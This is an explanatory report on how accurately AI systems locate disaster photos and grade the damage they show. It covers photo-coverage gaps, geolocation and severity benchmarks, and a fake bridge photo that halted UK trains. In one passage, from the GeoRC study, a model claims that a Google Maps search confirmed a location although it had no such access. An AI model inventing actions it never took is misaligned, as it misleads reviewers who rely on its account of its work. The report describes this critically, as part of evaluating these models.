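A map of public photos shows where people took and shared pictures, which is only loosely related to where the damage is. Suppose a hurricane wrecks a fishing town of 3,000 people and cuts off its power and phone signal. It also floods a few streets in a city of 300,000 an hour inland. By evening, people in the city have shared 200 photos, and no one in the town has shared any. A duty officer who assumes the photos show where the damage is worst will send crews to the city.

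The town could be blank on the map for several reasons. It may be unharmed. Its residents may have no signal, no charged phones or more urgent things to do than take pictures. They may be older or poorer and seldom use the platforms that volunteers search, or they may post in closed groups that outsiders can't see. Nobody may have searched for the town's name. An officer can't tell from the map alone which of these explanations apply.

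The ten-year PhotoMappers study found this unevenness throughout the project's archive. The states with the most records changed from year to year, depending on which disasters prompted a mission. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to where disasters strike, where people take photos, where volunteers take part and where agencies ask for help. They describe the archive as a record of the disasters people observed and mapped, rather than a systematic sample of those that occurred.

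The archive's coverage of disaster types is just as uneven. Hurricanes and other tropical cyclones account for 8,676 of its 12,663 records, or more than two-thirds. Floods account for 1,581, earthquakes for 350 and wildfires for only 56. The low wildfire count doesn't reflect the damage fires did in the United States over that decade, when they destroyed Paradise, Lahaina and parts of Los Angeles. One likely reason for the imbalance is that agencies get several days' notice of a hurricane, which gives them time to request a mission.

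The original photos may have been even more concentrated than the archive suggests. Li and colleagues started with 28,502 records. They removed those with the same or very similar coordinates, which left 14,440, and then removed repeated file names. Some of the discarded records were probably the same photo exported twice, but others may have been different photos of the same busy street.

Li and colleagues link the gaps to unequal internet access, differences in infrastructure and agencies' choices about which communities to map. They cite earlier research on Hurricane Sandy that found unequal "data shadows", meaning that some places left much more of a trace online than others. Their study doesn't compare the number of photos with the damage in each place, so it doesn't show how often the worst-hit areas had the fewest photos. Official coverage has gaps too. In the Pennsylvania case, public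 photos revealed damage in a county with hardly any emergency staff.

A manager can check blank areas on the photo map against information that doesn't depend on anyone posting, such as wind speeds, flood models or a list of failed phone masts. NC State News' *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas for Post-Hurricane Rescue Efforts* (2026) describes software that predicts which neighbourhoods rescuers should search first after a hurricane. If such software predicts heavy damage in the fishing town and nobody there has posted a photo, the manager has a reason to send a drone or a patrol.

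## How accurately AI finds where a disaster photo was taken

Software can help locate disaster photos, but it can't fill in the areas of the map that have none. A boat crew needs the right street, while a manager listing the worst-hit counties could accept an error of several kilometres. Researchers therefore report how often a system's answer falls within 1 km of the true location, within 25 km, and so on up to continental distances. To locate a photo, they have tried matching it against a gallery of reference images, estimating a probability for every point on the globe, and asking a vision-language model to reason from what is visible.

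### Matching a photo against a gallery

A gallery search, as in the PhotoMappers study, uses a neural network to turn the Texas photo and each reference image into a vector, a list of roughly a thousand numbers. The network has to produce similar vectors for a road seen from a car and the same road seen from above. Each round of training uses a disaster photo, a reference image of the same spot and many reference images of other spots. It adjusts the network so that the photo's vector becomes more like the matching image's vector and less like the others.

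The system then compares the Texas photo's vector, a, with each gallery vector, b, using cosine similarity:

S(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line cancels the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The system ranks the gallery by this score and returns the coordinates of the top place. R@1 is the share of photos for which the top place is correct. R@5 and R@10 are the shares for which the correct place is in the top five or ten.

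Some gallery images, such as a straight road between trees, resemble so many photos that they rank first for dozens of them. Sinkhorn re-ranking corrects this by rescaling the table of similarities between photos and places until each row and column adds up to one, so that a bland place can no longer be the best match for every photo. The correction assumes one photo per place, which is true of the tests below. In a real disaster, however, thirty people may photograph the same collapsed bridge, and re-ranking could match some of their photos to the wrong place.

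### Estimating a probability over the globe

A gallery search returns a top match even when the photo could be from almost anywhere. *Towards Generative Location Awareness for Disaster Response* (Li, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) describes ProbGLC, a system that estimates both a photo's location and how uncertain that location is. It uses flow matching. In training, the software takes a photo with a known location, picks a random point on Earth, and chooses a position along the shortest path between that point and the photo's location. The network learns to use the photo and the chosen position to predict the direction to the true location.

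For a new photo, the system starts at a random point and follows the network's directions in small steps until it reaches a possible location. It repeats this from many starting points. If the resulting locations cluster tightly over one town, the network found distinctive clues, while a spread along the whole Gulf Coast means it found little more than palm trees and water.

ProbGLC summarises the cloud in a localizability score, the negative entropy of the distribution:

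L(c) = ∫ p(x | c) log₂ p(x | c) dx

Here c is the photo, x is a point on the globe, and p is the probability density the model gives to that point. A simplified version divides the globe into equal cells. If the model puts all the probability in one cell, the score is 0. An even split between two cells gives −1, and an even spread over 1,024 cells gives −10. In practice, the software estimates the score from 10,000 samples.

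The team proposes putting high-scoring photos straight onto the crisis map, and either sending low-scoring ones to an analyst or flying a drone over the estimated area. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the score measures only how concentrated the model's guesses are, and they can be concentrated on the wrong town.

ProbGLC uses a probability method that can find the region where a photo was taken, then searches a gallery for matching images, which can narrow the location to a street. In the main tests, the search covered only places within 50 km of the initial estimate.

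### Reasoning from signs, roads and buildings

Skilled people locate photos by elimination. Radu Casapu is the 2025 world champion of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street scene is. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how he worked out where one country road was. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed it to northern Portugal or Galicia, in north-western Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia.

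A user can ask a vision-language model to locate a photo from its signs, roads and buildings, without a gallery. The model can also use the post's caption, which helps if the caption is right. Researchers use these models to propose a location and to check one that a gallery search has found.

### What GRDisaster found on 8,780 sets of images

The most detailed test on disaster photos is GRDisaster, for which Yin and colleagues used PhotoMappers images from 2018 to 2024. Removing duplicates left about 13,500 photos. The team found street-level and satellite images for just over 9,000 of the photos' locations, then removed irrelevant and unusable pictures by hand. This left 8,780 sets, each with a disaster photo, a street-level view and a satellite view. They trained the network on 7,024 sets and tested it on the other 1,756, and no location appeared in both groups.

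When matching photos against satellite images alone, the best network ranked the correct location first for 26.59% of photos (R@1), compared with 3% to 6% for older networks. Most of the improvement came from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network trained further for this task. R@1 was 29.04% with street-level images alone and 39.12% with both types, and re-ranking raised the combined result to 43.85%. A random guess would be right about once in 1,756 tries.

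The distances give a fuller picture than R@1, because a wrong gallery image may still be from around the corner.

| Method in GRDisaster | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 750 km | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite gallery | 28.25% | 33.20% | 48.35% | 76.25% | 218.67 km |
| Street-level gallery | 31.44% | 35.71% | 50.34% | 75.40% | 193.99 km |
| Both | 41.40% | 45.62% | 58.60% | 81.44% | 65.31 km |
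| Both, with re-ranking | 45.96% | 49.72% | 62.19% | 82.12% | 27.29 km |
| Probability over the globe, best version | 0.06% | 10.76% | 60.93% | 86.56% | 129.34 km |

Most of the system's answers were either nearly right or far off, so the median error of 27.29 km is not a typical error. Fewer than 4% of the photos had errors between 1 km and 25 km, and almost 38% were placed more than 200 km from their true location. Because few photos had errors near the median, a small change in the results can move it a lot. Re-ranking brought only about 4% more of the photos within 25 km, but it cut the median from 65 km to 27 km.

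The probability method placed only 0.06% of the photos (one in 1,756) within 1 km of their true location, but it beat every gallery search at 750 km. A manager could use it to identify the state a photo came from, but not to decide where to send a truck.

When the team matched ordinary street-level images against the satellite images, R@1 was 89.01%. The network therefore links ordinary streets to their views from above well, and the main difficulty is with disaster photos, such as one a resident takes from an upstairs window of a street under water or debris. Yin and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the damage itself, odd viewpoints, blocked views, narrow framing, and the time between the reference image and the disaster.

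### Why a live search would be harder

In this test, each of the 1,756 photos had its own street-level and satellite images among the 1,756 candidates, so the system could always succeed by picking the best match. In a live search, nobody knows beforehand whether the candidates include the street in the photo. If they don't, the system will still return its top-ranked candidate, which will be wrong.

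A live gallery would also be much larger. A county of 2,000 square kilometres, divided into 100-metre squares, has 200,000 candidate places, more than a hundred times as many as the test, and many would be near-identical stretches of suburban road. But an agency that searched only the storm's path would rule out the errors of several hundred kilometres.

The photos were also easier to locate than a typical batch. The PhotoMappers archive keeps only photos that a volunteer has located. GRDisaster then dropped places without usable reference images, which probably removed more rural roads than city streets. The team also sorted the places by latitude and longitude before spreading them evenly over training and testing, so test photos often came from the same areas and disasters as the training photos. The 43.85% therefore applies to new photos of disasters already in the training data, and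 it could be a good deal lower for a new disaster in a new region.

### Ten years of PhotoMappers

Li and colleagues ran the same kind of search on photos from the project's whole history, using 2,347 of them for testing. With both types of reference image and re-ranking, R@1 was 40.90%, close to GRDisaster's figure. R@5 was 61.10% and R@10 was 69.45%.

One proposal is for AI to supply a shortlist and a person to choose from it. For 28.55% of the photos, the right place was on a list of ten but not at the top, so a careful volunteer could recover it. For another 30.55%, all ten suggestions were wrong, even though the gallery contained the right place. A volunteer who assumes that the answer must be on the list will pick a wrong place for about three photos in ten, so the form needs a "none of these" button and volunteers need to be willing to press it.

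R@1 also varied with the year the photos were from, ranging from 25.00% to 65.07%. It was 30.05% for 2017, peaked at 65.07% for 2023, then fell to 50.26% for 2024 and 49.46% for 2025. The team ran one current system on all the photos, so these differences come from the mix of disasters and places each year, not from changes in AI. A year with many clear pictures of town streets will score better than one with many close-ups of fallen trees.

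Accuracy also varied by disaster type. R@1 was 56.30% for floods and 45.25% for tropical cyclones. Both are above the overall figure, which implies that other types, such as tornadoes and earthquakes, scored lower on average. That would make sense, since floodwater usually leaves buildings standing and a tornado may not. Wildfires had the highest score, 81.82%, but wildfire photos are rare in the archive. Nine correct out of eleven would produce that percentage, so it isn't a reliable basis for a manager's plans.

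An emergency manager cannot know in advance whether the software will correctly locate 25% or 65% of the photos from the next disaster. One way to find out is to have volunteers locate the first fifty photos by hand and compare their answers with the software's.

### Why ProbGLC reports 86%

The abstract of Li and colleagues' ProbGLC paper reports 86% accuracy within 1 km, almost double GRDisaster's figure. That result comes from MultiIAN, a dataset of 5,706 pairs of ground and satellite images, all related to Hurricane Ian. In the same paper, ProbGLC placed only 45% to 47% of photos within 1 km on SAGINDisaster, a set of 2,080 pairs from seven fires, hurricanes, tornadoes and floods across the United States. That is about what GRDisaster achieved on its own mixture of disasters.

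A single hurricane covers a limited area, so even a wrong match may not be far off. In the paper's baseline tests, a matching network with no training on either dataset came within 25 km for 96% of the Ian photos but only 62% of the mixed ones.

At 1 km, the untrained network did equally badly on both datasets, at about 13%, so the small area doesn't explain the Ian result at that distance. The Ian figure rose to 86% only after the researchers trained the system on other photos from the same hurricane. Training used four-fifths of the pairs, or more than 4,500 photos with known locations, about ten times as many as PhotoMappers volunteers located during Ian. The 86% is a realistic target for sorting a large backlog weeks after a storm, but not on the first day, when nobody has the training data.

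Image matching alone scored the same at 1 km on both datasets as it did with the probability estimate added, so the estimate doesn't explain the 86% either. The estimate did help at longer range. In one comparison, it raised the share of mixed-disaster photos located to within 200 km from 76% to 85%.

### Asking a model to check the match

If the gallery search is wrong more than half the time, a second check could catch some of its mistakes. Yin and colleagues gave vision-language models a disaster photo and the street-level and satellite images the search had picked, then asked whether they matched. Their prompt listed 30 things to compare, such as the outline of a building or the direction of a road. They also told the models to ignore the damage and to accept a match if the photo fitted only part of the reference scene.

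On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o was right 69.00% of the time, Qwen3.6-27B 65.15% and InternVL3-8B 64.20%. The paper notes that these figures are higher than those of the location methods, but the comparison means little because the search had to pick one place out of 1,756.

A fairer baseline is to answer "wrong match" every time. The models checked results from the best network, but the paper doesn't give the number of cases or the share that were correct. If those results were re-ranked, 43.85% of the matches were right and the baseline would score about 56%. Without re-ranking, 39.12% were right and the baseline would score about 61%. GPT-4o therefore beat the baseline by 8 to 13 percentage points, which shows some skill but not enough to let it approve locations by itself.

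Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. Accepting a wrong match can send a crew to the wrong street, while rejecting a right one wastes a volunteer's time. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, separate the two in a test of five models on photos from 30 cities. They gave each model a photo and a claimed location, and asked whether the photographer had stood within 150 metres of that location. They scored the answers with d′, which measures how well a model tells true claims from false ones, regardless of whether it tends to say yes or no. A d′ of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct when half the claims are true and the model favours neither answer.

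No model reached a d′ of 1 at the precision that location checks need. Ranking the models by accuracy instead of d′ reversed their order, because some strongly favoured one answer. When the models accepted a false claim, they gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 83.8% of cases, so most of these errors would remain if an agency discarded low-confidence answers.

Disaster posts usually come with a caption, and Zhang and Wang also tested how an imprecise one affects accuracy. They told the models, truthfully, that the user had taken the photo near a certain landmark, but the landmark could be up to 6 km away. When the image had few readable clues, the typical error equalled the distance to the landmark, which means the models were repeating the hint. With clearer images, they relied more on what was visible, although one of the five models was less accurate with the hint than without it. Warning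 the models that the user might be mistaken helped only when the image was clear.

A dark photo of brown water has few clues to where it was taken. If its caption names the wrong neighbourhood, a model may repeat the error and appear to have confirmed it. Even a correct match doesn't show that the photo is genuine.

### The right place with invented evidence

A reviewer could catch more of these mistakes if the model's reasons were reliable. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao et al., 2026) tested models' reasons using 500 street scenes from GeoGuessr. Three expert players, including Casapu, wrote 800 explanations of how they would locate the scenes. The researchers then asked models to locate the same scenes and explain their answers.

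The best models came close to the experts at naming the country. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 91.20% of the scenes, Gemini 3 Pro for 90.40% and GPT-5 for 88.40%, while the experts scored between 90.00% and 97.33%.

The researchers also measured how closely the models' explanations matched the experts'. Another AI model compared each point in a model's explanation with the expert's points and calculated an F1 score from the overlap. The experts averaged about 57 out of 100 when scored against one another, because two people can locate a scene from different clues. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored about 44. As a baseline, the researchers gave a language model the correct city and country but no picture, and had it make up an explanation. Those explanations scored 18, and some small open models did only slightly better.

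Among the large commercial models, GPT-4.1 gave the best explanations but had the lowest country accuracy, at 77.80%. So a model that locates photos more accurately doesn't necessarily explain its answers better.

Some of the errors would badly mislead a reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine. It reported blurry Cyrillic letters on a bus stop and read them as part of a nearby city's name. It also wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact street, although it had no access to Google Maps. In another case, it called a roadside post with an orange reflector the standard German design and placed the scene in Germany, but the road was in Czechia.

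Talreja and colleagues observed that the models tended to settle on an answer first and then find reasons for it. The models also missed small details that the experts used, such as the striped ends of a bridge in Panama or snow poles far down a Norwegian road. The researchers suggest that models may lose such details when they shrink the image before processing it.

The 12-point gap between GPT-4.1 and the experts is somewhat uncertain. The AI judge differed from human graders by about 12 points on a typical explanation, although much of that difference should average out over 800 explanations. The experts sometimes used the game's compass, which the models didn't have. A model could also lose points for a true clue that the expert hadn't mentioned. The imaginary map search is still a fault despite these uncertainties. A reviewer should find each claimed sign or building in the photo before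 giving the explanation any weight.

### Frontier models in 2026

General-purpose models have improved quickly but not steadily. In June 2025 Bellingcat, an investigative group known for locating photos from conflicts, tested chatbots on its staff's holiday pictures, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. Two months later, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, Google's AI Mode came first, and the new GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Only AI Mode identified a beach hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands; GPT-5's stronger versions placed it in France. Those models are now old, but an agency could still see accuracy fall if a supplier replaces the model it has tested.

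By late 2026, general models had overtaken systems built specially for geolocation, at least on fair tests. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?* that standard tests had favoured the specialised systems. In four of the five test sets they examined, most test photos came from people whose other photos were in the reference data, so a system could recognise a photographer's camera and habits instead of the place.

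Three specialised methods lost between 27 and 39 percentage points of country accuracy on a large street-scene test when their reference photos excluded images by the photographers in the test set. Removing the same number of images at random changed accuracy by little more than one point. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, which use no reference photos, rose to first and second place. GRDisaster is less exposed to this overlap between photographers because its gallery holds street-level and satellite images rather than people's snapshots, but the same resident's photos could have appeared in both its training and test sets.

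A fire chief needs to know more than the country where a photo was taken, but accuracy falls quickly at shorter distances. In *Not Where You Think* (2026), a study of location privacy, Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.71% of photos within 1 km. Its median error was 9.24 km, but its mean error was 520.93 km because a few answers were very far off. On the photos in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 17.00% within 2 km and GPT-5.5 placed 13.16%. The same paper describes a system that proposes places and then verifies them. The extra work brought a modest gain with Gemini 3 Flash, raising the share of photos placed within 500 metres from 14.92% to 16.87%.

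These percentages are lower than GRDisaster's 45.96% within 1 km, but the models had no short list of places that was sure to include the right one. The models may also have seen some of the test photos in training. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* that researchers rarely use images that are absent from every public dataset. Fresh disaster photos are absent from all of them.

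No single model is best at everything. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5's accuracy at naming places ranged from 27.3% to 88.9%, depending on how specific the answer had to be. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.7% on the questions where Fable 5 scored 27.3%.

AI models locate images more accurately than some groups of people, but not all. In *GeoAgent* (2026), where models could move around a street scene, Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 5 km and named the right city half the time. The human reference group had a median error of 995.9 km and named the right city for 7.1% of the scenes. GeoRC's champions, however, still had a slight lead over the best models. PhotoMappers volunteers differ from both groups because they can read the original post, look up the gas station's name, open street-level images of the likely road and ask a colleague. A useful trial would give the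 same new disaster photos to volunteers, to a current model, and to volunteers with the model's suggestions, and record how long each took and how far off they were.

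## How accurately AI judges damage from a photo

Even if the Texas photo has the right coordinates, the duty officer still has to learn what it shows and how urgent it is. AI tools are used for four tasks: deciding whether a photo is relevant, naming the hazard, grading the severity of the damage, and inferring what help people need. A model can do well at one task and badly at another.

| Task | What the photo can show | What has to come from elsewhere |
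|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Brown water across a road | Whether the water is from this flood or last year's |
| Hazard | Flooding | Whether heavy rain or a failed dam caused it |
| Severity | Water up to a car's door handles | Damage behind walls and under the water |
| Need | A person on the car's roof | Who else is trapped, and whether a boat is already on its way |

The photo holds less of the answer the further down the table one goes.

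### Relevance and questions about the scene

Few tests measure relevance well, because researchers usually build them from images that software or people have already accepted as showing a disaster. Diba and colleagues, for example, used a model to screen images for their benchmark, so its scores don't reflect any real disaster photos that the model rejected by mistake.

*DisasterVQA* (Al-Mohannadi, Firoz and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test for false alarms, in which a model mistakes a harmless picture for a disaster. Twelve of its 1,395 images show scenes, such as fireworks, that only resemble disasters. GPT-4.1-mini answered every yes-or-no question about them correctly, and Pixtral-12B got 88% right. But the twelve images came with only 21 questions of all types, and a model with a 10% error rate would still get all 21 right about one time in nine. Among the errors the paper reports,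 two models labelled a fire dancer as a person on fire, and another mistook a calm flooded forest for the aftermath of a wildfire.

The rest of the benchmark consists of questions about real disasters. GPT-4o drafted them, then two annotators and two senior researchers corrected and selected them, leaving 4,405. GPT-4.1-mini had the best overall scores of the seven models, with 91% on the 2,153 yes-or-no questions, 83% on the 559 open questions, and an F1 score of 0.85 on the 1,693 multiple-choice questions.

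Yes-or-no questions are the easiest format because random guessing gets half of them right and the wording indicates what to look for. Even so, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-32B both answered "no" when asked whether a vehicle was under water in a photo that clearly showed a submerged vehicle.

The models were less accurate at counting. On open questions about how many people or assets were exposed, they averaged about 58%, and the weakest scored 43%. They undercounted the lanes blocked by a landslide and sometimes chose contradictory answers. On multiple-choice questions about floodwater, such as its depth, they averaged an F1 score of only 0.63.

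Among yes-or-no questions, the models scored lowest on those about access, such as whether a road is usable, with scores between 72% and 84%. Yet they averaged 90% on open questions about access. The category scores probably depend a good deal on how the questions are worded and on the small number of questions in each group.

### Naming the hazard

DisasterVLG, a dataset by Diba and colleagues, provides a much larger test. It contains 1.24 million images from 142 countries, of which 38,254 form the test set. The team trained open Qwen3.5 models on the rest. The adapted 9-billion-parameter model correctly named the type of incident in 81.52% of the test images, compared with 78.85% for GPT-5 and 74.20% for the same Qwen model before this training. With this many images, the 2.67-point gap between the adapted model and GPT-5 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the labels may explain part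 of it.

GPT-5 wrote those labels. For each image it produced a caption, a likely incident type and the visible evidence, and the team grouped the roughly 12,000 resulting incident types into 29 categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro then audited the test set and proposed corrections. Human reviewers inspected 2% to 5% of the proposals and judged about 70% of the major ones correct. The team accepted all the major edits, presumably including some wrong ones. Two experts then checked 1,500 test images, with a third to settle disagreements, and found that 14 incident labels, or 0.9%, needed changing.

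GPT-5 matches only 79% of the labels, even though it wrote most of them itself and experts found almost all of them correct. Overlapping categories may partly explain this. A photo of a collapsed apartment block could go under "earthquake" or "urban structural damage", and an expert shown either label may accept it. If GPT-5 gives one label as annotator and the other when it answers the test prompt, its answer counts as an error. Most of the confusion is among earthquakes, urban structural damage and road accidents, which fits this explanation.

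When one of the tested models also writes the labels, the score measures agreement with that model's labelling habits as well as accuracy. The adapted 9B model had learned those habits from almost 1.2 million examples. The effect is clearer in its written explanations, which beat GPT-5's by 21.85 points on a measure of shared wording but by only 4.4 points on a measure of factual agreement with the reference.

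DisasterVLG can still show that extra training brought a small open model up to GPT-5's level on this task, and which hazards the models confuse. It can't reveal mistakes that GPT-5 made as annotator and the adapted model copied, because those answers are scored as correct. The expert check suggests that such mistakes are rare when the photo contains enough information to determine the answer. When it doesn't, the experts had no more information than GPT-5 did.

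Yang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID*, ran a smaller test with labels from an older dataset. On 188 photos of six hazards, GPT-5-mini was right 92% of the time, ChatGPT-5.1 88% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86%. All three recognised at least 97% of the wildfires and 99% of the hurricanes, but only 50% to 58% of the earthquakes. Earthquakes leave rubble, but so do other events, such as gas explosions. At these rates, a filter set to keep only earthquake photos would discard almost half of them.

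### Where the models do worse

Accuracy also varies by region, but the lowest-scoring region differs between the two large benchmarks. In DisasterVLG, South America was the hardest region, with sharp drops for wildfires, urban fires and storms, while Europe and Oceania had the best results overall. In DisasterVQA, multiple-choice scores were lowest for the Middle East, with F1 between 0.60 and 0.72. Scores on open questions were lowest for North America, at 35% to 59%, although results for that region were consistently strong in DisasterVLG.

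The disagreement may be partly because 2,279 of DisasterVQA's 4,405 questions have no region label, which leaves few for each region. The mix of hazards and questions also differs by region, and accuracy can vary by hazard. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4.1-mini was least accurate for storms and floods, at 85% to 86%, compared with 96% to 100% for fires and wildfires.

Uneven training data is another possible cause. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports that South American countries appear in 1.8% of the captions it examined in large image-text datasets, and African countries in 3.8%. But models had their highest multiple-choice scores in DisasterVQA on photos from Africa, so scarce training data can't be the whole explanation. An agency would learn more from testing a model on a few hundred photos of its own past disasters than from either regional ranking.

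### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

People open the images in order of their severity grades. For GRDisaster, Yin and colleagues had three models grade PhotoMappers images as low, medium or high severity. The instructions defined each level for six kinds of evidence, including flooding, buildings and road access. For example, a road with minor debris counts as low and an impassable one as high. A fourth model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, supplied the reference grades, and two experts checked 20% of them.

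| Model | Same grade as the reference | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 15.5% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.1% | 6.6% | 22.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.8% | 4.1% | 62.0% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-27B are less than three percentage points apart on accuracy, but when they are wrong, GPT-4o more often grades damage too low and Qwen usually grades it too high. Out of 1,000 images, GPT-4o would underrate the damage in 155 and overrate it in 106, while Qwen would underrate it in 66 and overrate it in 223.

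The effect on the queue depends on how many images are urgent. Suppose that 200 of the images should be graded high, 300 medium and 500 low. Suppose also that every error is by one level and that errors are spread evenly across the images they could affect. Reviewers look at one image a minute, starting with those the model graded high, which they take in no particular order.

GPT-4o puts 62 of the 200 urgent images in the medium pile and about 40 medium images in the high pile, which then holds 178 images, 138 of them urgent. Qwen ranks only 26 urgent images too low, but it puts 84 medium images in the high pile, which then holds 258 images, 174 of them urgent.

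After 178 minutes, the reviewers using GPT-4o have finished their high pile and seen 138 urgent images, while those using Qwen are still working through theirs and have seen about 120. After 258 minutes, the Qwen team has seen 174 urgent images and the GPT-4o team, which has moved on to its medium pile, has seen about 155. In this example, a team with three hours would do better with GPT-4o and a team with more than four hours would do better with Qwen, even though the two models are almost equally accurate.

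InternVL3-8B underrated the fewest images, but it is the only model that can't sort them, because it would push 620 of the 1,000 up the queue. An agency that looked only at how many images each model underrated would choose it.

The reference grades lean slightly low. The two experts agreed with Gemini's overall grade for 91.5% and 94.9% of the images they checked, but they were reviewing its answers instead of grading from scratch, which tends to raise agreement. When they disagreed with Gemini, they usually thought its grade was too low. The tested models may therefore underrate damage a little more often than the table shows.

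Some kinds of damage are also easier to grade than others. GPT-4o matched the reference for 79.0% of images on building damage and 77.7% on flooding, but for only 64.0% on road access, 60.5% on infrastructure and 52.8% on debris. Qwen did better than GPT-4o on debris, at 66.3%. For infrastructure, a photo may show that a utility pole is leaning but not whether the power is out.

### The middle grades

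Other models also overrate moderate damage. *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization*, a study led from the University of Oulu, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 129 tweets with photos. The model graded 17 of the 22 mild cases as severe. Its overall accuracy was 73.64%, slightly below the 74.42% it would have scored by answering "severe" every time, since 96 of the 129 cases were severe.

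The team then trained the model further on explanations that people had checked. Accuracy rose to 78.29%, and the model got 10 of the 22 mild cases right instead of 2. But it underrated 9 severe cases, up from 7.

Before this training, the model graded a museum standing in Hurricane Harvey's floodwater as having little or no damage because the roof looked intact. Afterwards, it graded the damage as severe, citing possible internal damage as one reason. It also graded a forest fire as severe, partly because the fire "likely causes widespread destruction beyond the visible area". Both grades match the labels, but they are based partly on guesses about damage that the photos don't show. Guessing may be sensible for a flooded museum, but a reviewer should still be able to tell which parts of the explanation describe the photo and which are guesses.

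### Newer models and misplaced confidence

All these tests use models older or smaller than the best available in late 2026. None includes Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-6.1 Sol, which led a recent geolocation comparison. The experts' high agreement with Gemini 3.6 Flash suggests that newer models may grade severity better, but the experts saw the model's answers before judging them.

The RAPID tests, from June 2026, cover somewhat newer models than GPT-4o and give little reason to assume steady progress. Gemini 3 Pro had the best result on hurricane damage, 62.7%, when given both a street-level and a satellite image. On wildfire photos it came last of five models with 44.2%, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 59.0%. The wildfire grades came from official damage inspections in Los Angeles, not from an AI model, and had five levels instead of three. Most errors were off by one level.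 The hurricane test had only 150 image pairs, and Yang and colleagues put the plausible range for the 62.7% at 55% to 70%.

As with locations, having people check only the low-confidence answers works only if the software gives its wrong answers low confidence. In *DamageArbiter*, the same group (Yang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this for damage grades on 2,556 street-view images of Horseshoe Beach, Florida, after Hurricane Milton. An image-only network trained on these images graded 74.33% correctly. Its overconfidence error, which measures wrong grades given with a wide margin of confidence, was 70.58%.

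DamageArbiter compares the grades from models that use the image, a written description of it, or both. When they disagree, a simple statistical model chooses among them. This raised accuracy only to 75.85%, but it cut the overconfidence error to 16.45%. For human review, the drop in overconfidence matters far more than the gain in accuracy, because a low-confidence grade can prompt someone to look at the image. All the images came from one small town after one storm, so both the grades and the confidence scores could be less reliable in a different disaster.

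### From damage to need

To decide what help to send, responders need to know what a building is for, which roads are open and which crews are free, as well as the building's damage grade.

*DisasterInsight* (Tehrani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this step, but with satellite images instead of public photos. After extra training, two models graded damage to individual buildings correctly about 89% and 90% of the time. On questions about which building should get priority, scores for all the models tested ranged from 14.3% to 38.1%. These priority scores are consistent with a test of only 42 questions, which would be too few to rank the models reliably, but the drop from grading damage to setting priorities is large.

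The models' trouble with building types may contribute to it. The best ones identified a building's function correctly 93.3% of the time, but most of the buildings were homes, so a model that labeled nearly everything a home would score well even if it missed rarer types such as hospitals. When Tehrani and colleagues gave every type of building equal weight, the best F1 score was 37.0%.

RAPID also writes reports with recommended actions. Three doctoral students in geography and an AI judge rated these reports from 1 to 5. Reports from most models scored around 4 or higher for factual consistency, but typically only 2.0 to 2.8 for the feasibility of the recommended actions. One report suggested clearing road debris, inspecting structures and treating mould, which would apply to almost any street after a hurricane. Emergency managers might have given even lower scores. Software can reasonably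 sort photos by visible damage, but somebody who knows the local situation should decide what help to send.

### No fabricated images in the tests

None of these benchmarks contains a labelled set of fabricated images, so they can't show how a model responds to one. Diba and colleagues write that DisasterVLG's images are "collected, not generated", but the Twitter posts they collected could still include fakes. Al-Mohannadi and colleagues state that DisasterVQA does not evaluate authenticity or misinformation. GRDisaster uses photos that PhotoMappers administrators had already vetted, while most of the severity tests in RAPID and DamageArbiter use street-view images.

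High scores on these tests therefore don't protect against fabricated images. A severity grader can rate a convincing fake as real damage, just as a relevance filter can let it through, and the more severe the damage it shows, the higher the fake will go in the queue.

Software can also alter genuine evidence before a reviewer sees it. RAPID tries to improve dark or blurry images before grading them, and one of its methods uses a Gemini model to produce an enhanced version. On 14 wildfire photos, this method lowered the average quality score from 0.61 to 0.57, and Yang and colleagues warn that such enhancement may distort the features that show damage. RAPID keeps the original image, which a reviewer should check before trusting a crack or waterline in the enhanced copy.

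## Fabricated images in hurricanes, earthquakes and floods

The damage benchmarks contain no labelled fakes, so the evidence on the effects of fabricated images comes from real events. Most of it is news reporting, which often does not separate effects on responders, such as a stopped train or a relocated search, from public confusion.

### The picture of Carlisle Bridge

On the night of 3 December 2025, people across Lancashire and the southern Lake District, in north-west England, felt a magnitude 3.3 earthquake. Nobody reported any damage, but a photograph, probably made with AI, spread on social media and appeared to show that part of Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, had broken. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains from about 00:30 and sent staff to inspect the bridge, which was undamaged. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated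 photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), the stoppage lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 services, including freight trains.

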